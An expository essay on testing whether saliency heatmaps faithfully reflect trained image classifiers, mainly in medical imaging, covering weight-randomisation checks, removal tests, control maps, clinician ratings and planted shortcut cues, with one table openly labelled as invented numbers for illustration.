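A heatmap that describes a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. In a randomisation test, the tester replaces the trained weights with random numbers, makes a new heatmap for the same image and measures how similar the two maps are. If the new map still looks like the original, the original can't have depended much on the learned weights, however sensible it looked.

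### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, scrambling one layer at a time from output to input. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same no matter how many layers they scrambled.

The group also trained networks on randomly reassigned labels. These networks memorised their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for its class.

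Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were scrambled, because both methods multiply by the pixel values. The signs of the scores were no longer related to the original signs, but a viewer who sees only absolute values can't notice this.

Adebayo and colleagues explain the outlines with a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. In slightly simplified notation, the gradient at pixel $p$ is

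$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_p}=\sum_{\delta} a_{p+\delta}\,w_\delta$$

where $w_\delta$ are the nine filter weights and $a$ is 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an even patch of the image, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some of them switch and the gradient changes. The argument holds for any weights, including random ones, so the map shows edges even if the network has learned nothing. Even a plain edge filter produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps.

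*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test on chest X-rays, using eight methods on networks that detected pneumonia or pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). A method passed if its maps from the trained and the scrambled network were less alike than the trained network's maps for two randomly chosen patients. Integrated Gradients and XRAI, a method that builds its map from whole regions, failed on both diseases. Gradient, SmoothGrad and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients failed only on pneumothorax.

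Guided Backpropagation passed on both, though it had failed on photographs. The pass mark may explain part of the difference. Chest X-rays all show the same ribs, heart and lungs, so if a method traces anatomy, two patients' maps can be very similar, and the map from the scrambled network then passes after only a moderate change. Although Guided Backpropagation's maps changed with the weights, the trained network's maps were not significantly better at finding the area affected by pneumonia than a random network's (*p* = .6).

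*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) tests saliency maps on a model retrained with randomly flipped labels. Gradient, XRAI and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients located the disease about as well as they had before the retraining.

Passing a randomisation test is only a minimum requirement. A program that drew fresh random noise each time would pass, since no two of its maps would match. The removal test would detect this program, so the two tests complement each other.

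### Brain MRI maps that survived a scrambled classifier

In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) applied the randomisation test to a network that sorted single brain MRI slices into three tumour types or no tumour with 97.9% accuracy. They compared only methods related to Grad-CAM, all of which build the heatmap from the network's internal feature maps. They first scrambled only the classifier head, the last part of the network, which turns the features into a diagnosis, and then scrambled deeper parts as well.

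The table gives the absolute rank correlation between the original and new maps, averaged over five random draws on 60 images. The last column shows how often the hottest pixel of the original map lay inside the tumour across 859 images.

| Method | Head scrambled | Down to a middle block | Down to a shallow block | Hottest pixel in tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | .539 | .387 | 12.2% |
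| LayerCAM | .920 | .553 | .575 | 30.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | .683 | .355 | .364 | 23.6% |
| Grad-CAM | .330 | .278 | .302 | 19.9% |
| HiResCAM | .265 | .276 | .304 | 25.4% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM (multi-scale) | .280 | .264 | .362 | 43.3% |

Scrambling the head left the network unable to classify, but the Eigen-CAM map did not change and the LayerCAM map hardly changed. LayerCAM was also the best of the existing methods at placing its hottest pixel inside the tumour. A doctor comparing maps by eye would probably have preferred LayerCAM to Grad-CAM, even though Grad-CAM's map depends far more on the diagnosis.

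Eigen-CAM gets its score because it displays the main pattern in the feature maps and never uses the head. LayerCAM uses gradients from the head but keeps only the positive ones. When the head's weights are random, roughly half of the many feature maps still get a positive weight, and their sum probably looks much like the original sum. Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients and has the third-highest correlation, which fits this explanation.

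Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues conclude that the Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM maps largely reflect image structure rather than what the network learned. That seems too strong, because both correlations fell to about .55 when the group also scrambled deeper layers. The maps depend on the learned features, but not on how the network turns those features into a diagnosis. If a network detected both the tumour and a scanner artefact but based its diagnosis only on the artefact, such a map could still highlight the tumour.

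The lower correlations are harder to interpret. Because the group took absolute values, two unrelated maps would also score above zero, so .28 may be close to chance. Comparing different patients' maps, as Arun and colleagues did, would have shown the correlation to expect by chance.

The study also found that a more plausible map can do worse on deletion. The group's method has a single-layer version and a multi-scale version, which adds detail from a shallower layer. The multi-scale map placed its hottest pixel inside the tumour more often (43.3% against 25.8%), but its deletion area was worse (.510 against .453). Their insertion areas were almost the same (.847 and .845). The group argues that a finely structured map removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less than removing one solid patch. They attribute the poor result to how altered medical images behave rather than to the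 map.

Shape is a plausible cause, since Song and colleagues found that it had a large effect in photographs of birds. But the group didn't test this, and the extra detail in the multi-scale map may instead have ranked some unimportant pixels too high. Shifting each map to a random place in the brain and running deletion again would distinguish the two explanations. If shape is the cause, the shifted multi-scale map should still do worse than the shifted single-layer map, by about the same amount.

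### Why an edge map could win a removal test

Guided Backpropagation tied for first in the glioma removal test, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that its maps don't depend on the network's weights. Both results can be correct, because a map can highlight voxels that matter to the network even if it doesn't depend on those weights.

Consider a map that only traces bright edges. On T1C, the active rim of a high-grade glioma is often the brightest structure with a sharp border, so the map ranks it near the top. Jin and colleagues replaced removed voxels with zero, so removing a voxel changes the input by the voxel's whole intensity. For small changes, the effect on the output is roughly

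$$\Delta y\approx-\sum_{i\in R} g_i\,x_i$$

where $R$ is the set of removed voxels, $x_i$ is a voxel's intensity and $g_i$ is its gradient. If the rim has an intensity of 900 and healthy tissue 300, removing a rim voxel changes the input three times as much. The map also removes the rim as one connected structure, while its shuffled copy scatters holes over the scan. Accuracy could therefore fall much faster with the edge map than with the shuffled copy, which gives a high ΔAUPC. (If the software has shifted the scans so that zero is the average intensity, very dark voxels change the input strongly too.)

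This explanation is consistent with Input×Gradient scoring only .16, even though its maps also favour bright voxels. The scores in its maps change sign from voxel to voxel, and Jin and colleagues set the negative ones to zero, which leaves gaps that an edge map doesn't have. If half of the rim's voxels lose their score, the rim stays partly visible after the program has removed the other half.

Nobody seems to have run the randomisation test on the glioma networks. These had far fewer layers than Adebayo and colleagues' photograph network, and the chest X-ray result shows that Guided Backpropagation's behaviour can vary. It may therefore have described the glioma networks correctly, but its removal score can't establish this without a control.

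### Control maps made without the model

A control map goes through the same removal test as the heatmaps but contains no information about the trained network. The numbers below are invented to show how to read the results:

| Map | How the tester makes it | ΔAUPC |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Uses the scan's own intensities as scores | .38 |
| Tumour mask | Ranks the voxels in an expert's outline first, in random order | .45 |
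| Edges | Applies an edge filter to each sequence | .49 |
| Scrambled network | Runs Guided Backpropagation on random weights | .50 |
| Heatmap under test | Runs Guided Backpropagation on the trained network | .53 |

The heatmap looks excellent compared with random removal, but it scores only .03 better than the map from the scrambled network, and that difference is all the learned weights contributed. The scrambled network is the closest control because its map has the same texture and shape as the heatmap. Brightness, edges and the tumour mask help to explain the rest of the score.

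On multi-sequence scans, a tumour mask on all four sequences shows how much the network depends on the tumour region as a whole. A mask on T1C alone is a stricter control, because it also includes the guess that T1C matters most. If that mask does as well as the heatmap, the tester has learned little from the heatmap that a radiologist couldn't have guessed without examining the network.

A heatmap that ties with a control may still be faithful. If the network relies on bright edges, a faithful map will resemble an edge map. One way to check is to train a second network on the same scans for a different task, such as predicting which hospital a scan came from. The edge map will stay the same, but a faithful heatmap should change if the second network uses different evidence.

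Arun and colleagues used a control of this kind to judge how well heatmaps find disease. They averaged all the expert outlines from the training and validation images into a single map and used it for every patient, regardless of the patient's own X-ray. This average map located disease as well as most of the heatmaps did. They scored each map by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a map covers the outlined area without spilling beyond it. For pneumothorax, the average map scored .142. Only XRAI did significantly better (.224), and four of the eight methods did significantly worse. For pneumonia, the average map scored .465, better than every method except XRAI (.519).

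### How neurosurgeons judged the maps

Jin and colleagues ran user studies on how doctors read heatmaps of multi-sequence scans. For the conference paper, they recruited five neurosurgical residents and one fellow. In a one-hour survey, the participants saw a network's prediction of glioma grade, the four MRI sequences and a heatmap for each sequence, shown slice by slice as a video. They rated how closely the highlighted areas matched their clinical judgement. Five of the six said they would look at such maps when they doubted a prediction, and five said they would use them to verify one.

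The participants hardly agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was .16. In the later study with 30 neurosurgeons, Jin and colleagues found an alpha of .528, still below the usual minimum of .667. Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement, was close to zero in both studies (−.017 and .009). Kappa treats ratings as separate categories, so 70 and 75 out of 100 count as complete disagreement. This may explain why it was so much lower than alpha in the larger study. The doctors seem to have shared a rough idea of which maps were good, but one doctor's rating was a poor predictor of another's.

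The doctors' ratings also gave no evidence that they recognised faithful maps. In the conference paper, LIME had the best removal score (.37) but an average rating of only .1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the plain gradient had a rating of .6 and a removal score of .05. Across all sixteen methods, the correlation between the published ratings and removal scores is about −.19. The ratings cover too few scans to show that doctors prefer unfaithful maps.

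Even so, Jin and colleagues saw doctors accept or reject predictions based on how sensible the maps looked. One neurosurgeon in the larger study would not trust a system that used areas outside the tumour, but found it reassuring to be able to see this. That reassurance is justified only if the map is faithful. Others were puzzled by the highlighted areas even when these matched their own knowledge, because the map didn't explain why an area mattered.

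### Whether a sensible map means a correct prediction

A doctor who uses heatmaps to catch errors needs the maps to look less plausible when the prediction is wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this with MSFI, the share of the heatmap's score inside the expert's outline, weighted by the importance of each sequence. The table gives the median for right and wrong predictions on the glioma scans, with 95% confidence intervals, for six of the sixteen methods:

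| Method | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Significantly higher when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | .55 (.54–.58) | .24 (.14–.44) | Yes |
| Feature Ablation | .70 (.66–.75) | .48 (.29–.67) | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | .83 (.79–.85) | .75 (.55–.81) | Yes |
| Shapley Value Sampling | .58 (.54–.61) | .38 (.27–.59) | No |
| Guided Backpropagation | .78 (.74–.79) | .76 (.57–.82) | No |
| Deconvolution | .47 (.44–.49) | .55 (.44–.57) | No |

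Occlusion had the largest difference, but the values for right and wrong predictions overlapped heavily. The overlap matters because right predictions are much more common than wrong ones. For example, a network about as accurate as the glioma networks would be right for 895 of 1,000 patients. If 55% of the maps for wrong predictions looked implausible, but only 10% of those for right predictions, a doctor who questioned every prediction with an implausible map would question about 58 wrong predictions and 90 right ones. The doctor would accept the other 47 wrong predictions.

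Part of the difference also came from the type of tumour. Every method had higher MSFI values for high-grade than for lower-grade gliomas. For example, MSFI could always be .8 for high-grade tumours and .5 for lower-grade ones, whether the prediction is right or wrong. If 85% of the right predictions but only 40% of the wrong ones concerned high-grade tumours, the average MSFI would be .755 for right predictions and .62 for wrong ones. Right predictions would seem to have better maps, although the map would contain no information about errors within either grade. When Jin and colleagues looked only at scans that the network had classified as high-grade, the difference remained significant only for Occlusion (*p* = .003) and Feature Ablation (*p* = .01). For scans classified as lower-grade, no method showed a significant difference.

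With about 74 test patients and an accuracy of 89.5%, each network made only roughly eight wrong predictions, and the five networks probably misclassified many of the same patients. The test could easily have missed a modest difference. On the knee scans, where errors were probably more common, right and wrong predictions had nearly the same MSFI for every method. Both medians were .25 for Guided Backpropagation and .20 for Occlusion.

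These results don't by themselves show that the maps were unfaithful. A network can base its prediction on the tumour but get the grade wrong, and a faithful map would then still look plausible. Either way, a plausible map gives a doctor little reason to trust the prediction. If, for example, 80% of the maps for right predictions and 78% of those for wrong ones look plausible, then at the accuracy above, a plausible map raises the probability that the prediction is right from 89.5% to only 89.7%.

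A doctor who assumes that a heatmap is faithful will become much more confident in the prediction when the map highlights a rim that the doctor had also noticed, because the network seems to have confirmed the doctor's reading independently. If the method highlights bright rims whatever the network does, the agreement confirms nothing, and the doctor may accept a wrong grade with more confidence. A map that is scattered because of the method can cause the reverse error, in which the doctor concludes that the network relied on healthy tissue and overrules a correct prediction.

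MSFI rose with the network's confidence on the glioma scans, with correlations between .18 and .60, but doctors can read the confidence without a map. In *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) propose replacing static explanations with calibrated confidence scores, warnings about unusual inputs and relevant reference cases. They argue that this would reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily.

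### The case for stable maps that match anatomy

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) makes the best case for judging heatmaps by plausibility. It compared seven ways of scoring heatmaps, using eight heatmap methods, several network designs and brain MRI from two large collections, UK Biobank and the Alzheimer's study ADNI. It checked the scores against local differences in brain tissue, the volumes of brain regions and expert radiologists' assessments. Many widely used scores had almost no correlation with this evidence, and often depended more on the network design than on the heatmap method. Only robustness did well throughout. It measures how similar the heatmaps are when the same network is retrained from different random starting weights.

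There is a good argument that heatmaps are evidence about the model when they agree across retrained networks and match measurements of brain tissue. Retrained networks start from different weights, so if their maps agree, something common to all of them must be responsible. The disease is an obvious candidate because it leaves the same traces in the scans each time. Measurements of brain tissue provide an independent check because they don't come from any of the networks. If a network predicts Alzheimer's disease accurately, a map that highlights shrunken brain regions is more believable than one that highlights random spots. These robustness checks also avoid feeding the network altered scans, which is the main weakness of removal tests.

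But the networks also share the heatmap method, which can itself make their maps similar. An edge map is perfectly stable because it doesn't depend on any network. A map of the average tissue loss in Alzheimer's disease, shown for every patient, would be just as stable and would match the anatomy, but it wouldn't explain any prediction. XRAI came close to this in the chest X-ray study. It was the best method at finding disease and had the most similar maps across retrained networks. On pneumonia, its maps were more consistent (.836 on a scale where 1 means identical) than the outputs of two networks trained to locate the disease (.802). However, it failed the randomisation test on both datasets.

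A faithful method can produce unstable maps because the networks themselves differ. Ren and colleagues found that networks with almost the same accuracy relied on the MRI sequences to different degrees, and that this reliance changed between training runs. Faithful maps of these networks should differ too, and a robustness score would penalise them for it. Maps can also be stable without being clinically relevant, for example if every retrained network uses the same shortcut, such as the brain outline left by skull-stripping.

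Agreement with anatomy can't show that a map is faithful unless the tester also knows that the map would have looked different if the network had used something else. The study presents robustness as a stand-in for clinical relevance, which is a different property from faithfulness. Subtracting the similarity between maps from a trained and a scrambled network would make the robustness measure more informative about the model. If maps from two trained networks have a similarity of .80 and maps from a trained and a scrambled network have a similarity of .78, the stability comes from the method or the image. If the second value is .20, most of the stability comes from what the networks learned.

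### Planted shortcuts

The most direct way to test whether a heatmap can fail to show what a network relies on is to deliberately train the network to use a shortcut. The tester adds a cue to the training images of one class, confirms that the network relies on it, and checks whether the heatmap highlights it.

Heatmaps can reveal that a network relies on a misleading cue when the cue is easy to see. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network trained on photographs in which a white square in the corner marked automobiles. Its accuracy was 98% with the square and 63% without it. On marked photographs, the hottest pixel lay inside the square in 96% of the gradient maps and 100% of the Grad-CAM maps. On unmarked photographs, it was still in that corner in 56% of the gradient maps and 92% of the Grad-CAM maps, which suggests that the network used information from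 the corner even when the square was missing.

Many medical shortcuts are less conspicuous. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays by recognising hospital-specific markers, a shortcut that a heatmap can show. But *RoentMod* (2025), which edits chest X-rays synthetically to expose shortcuts, notes that experts must review large sets of heatmaps to find even visible shortcuts. A cue can also lie close to the disease. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which gives away the diagnosis of pneumothorax because doctors insert it to treat that condition.

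Some cues that networks use are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work by the same group on networks that detected Alzheimer's disease on MRI. The group concluded that the networks used signs of the patient's sex and race, because the heatmaps for disease resembled the heatmaps for these characteristics. This comparison doesn't require anyone to recognise the cue, but it does need a control map, because the heatmaps would also resemble each other if the heatmap method merely traced the anatomy of the brain.

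It is hard to find a published medical study that shows a model relying on a planted cue while its heatmap highlights the lesion. Jin and colleagues come closest with their artificial tumours, because they controlled which MRI sequence revealed the grade. But the cue was the tumour's shape, so a heatmap that highlighted the tumour on T1C was correct. The experiment could detect a heatmap that favoured the wrong sequence, but not one that failed to show a shortcut elsewhere in the scan.

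A straightforward experiment on multi-sequence MRI would start by brightening the whole FLAIR image by 2% in every training scan of a high-grade tumour and leaving the other sequences unchanged. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, stresses that a network may encode a cue without relying on it, and recommends changing the cue while keeping the clinical content the same. The tester would therefore add or remove the extra brightness in test scans and count how many predictions change. If many do, the network relies on the cue, and a heatmap that highlights only the tumour has misreported the model.

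A diffuse cue like this could stay hidden even if the heatmap scored every voxel correctly. The extra brightness on FLAIR is spread over every brain voxel, so it could contribute more in total than the tumour does on T1C and still be too faint to see on the heatmap. Adding up the scores for each sequence would reveal the problem, as would restoring FLAIR to its normal brightness and rerunning the network.
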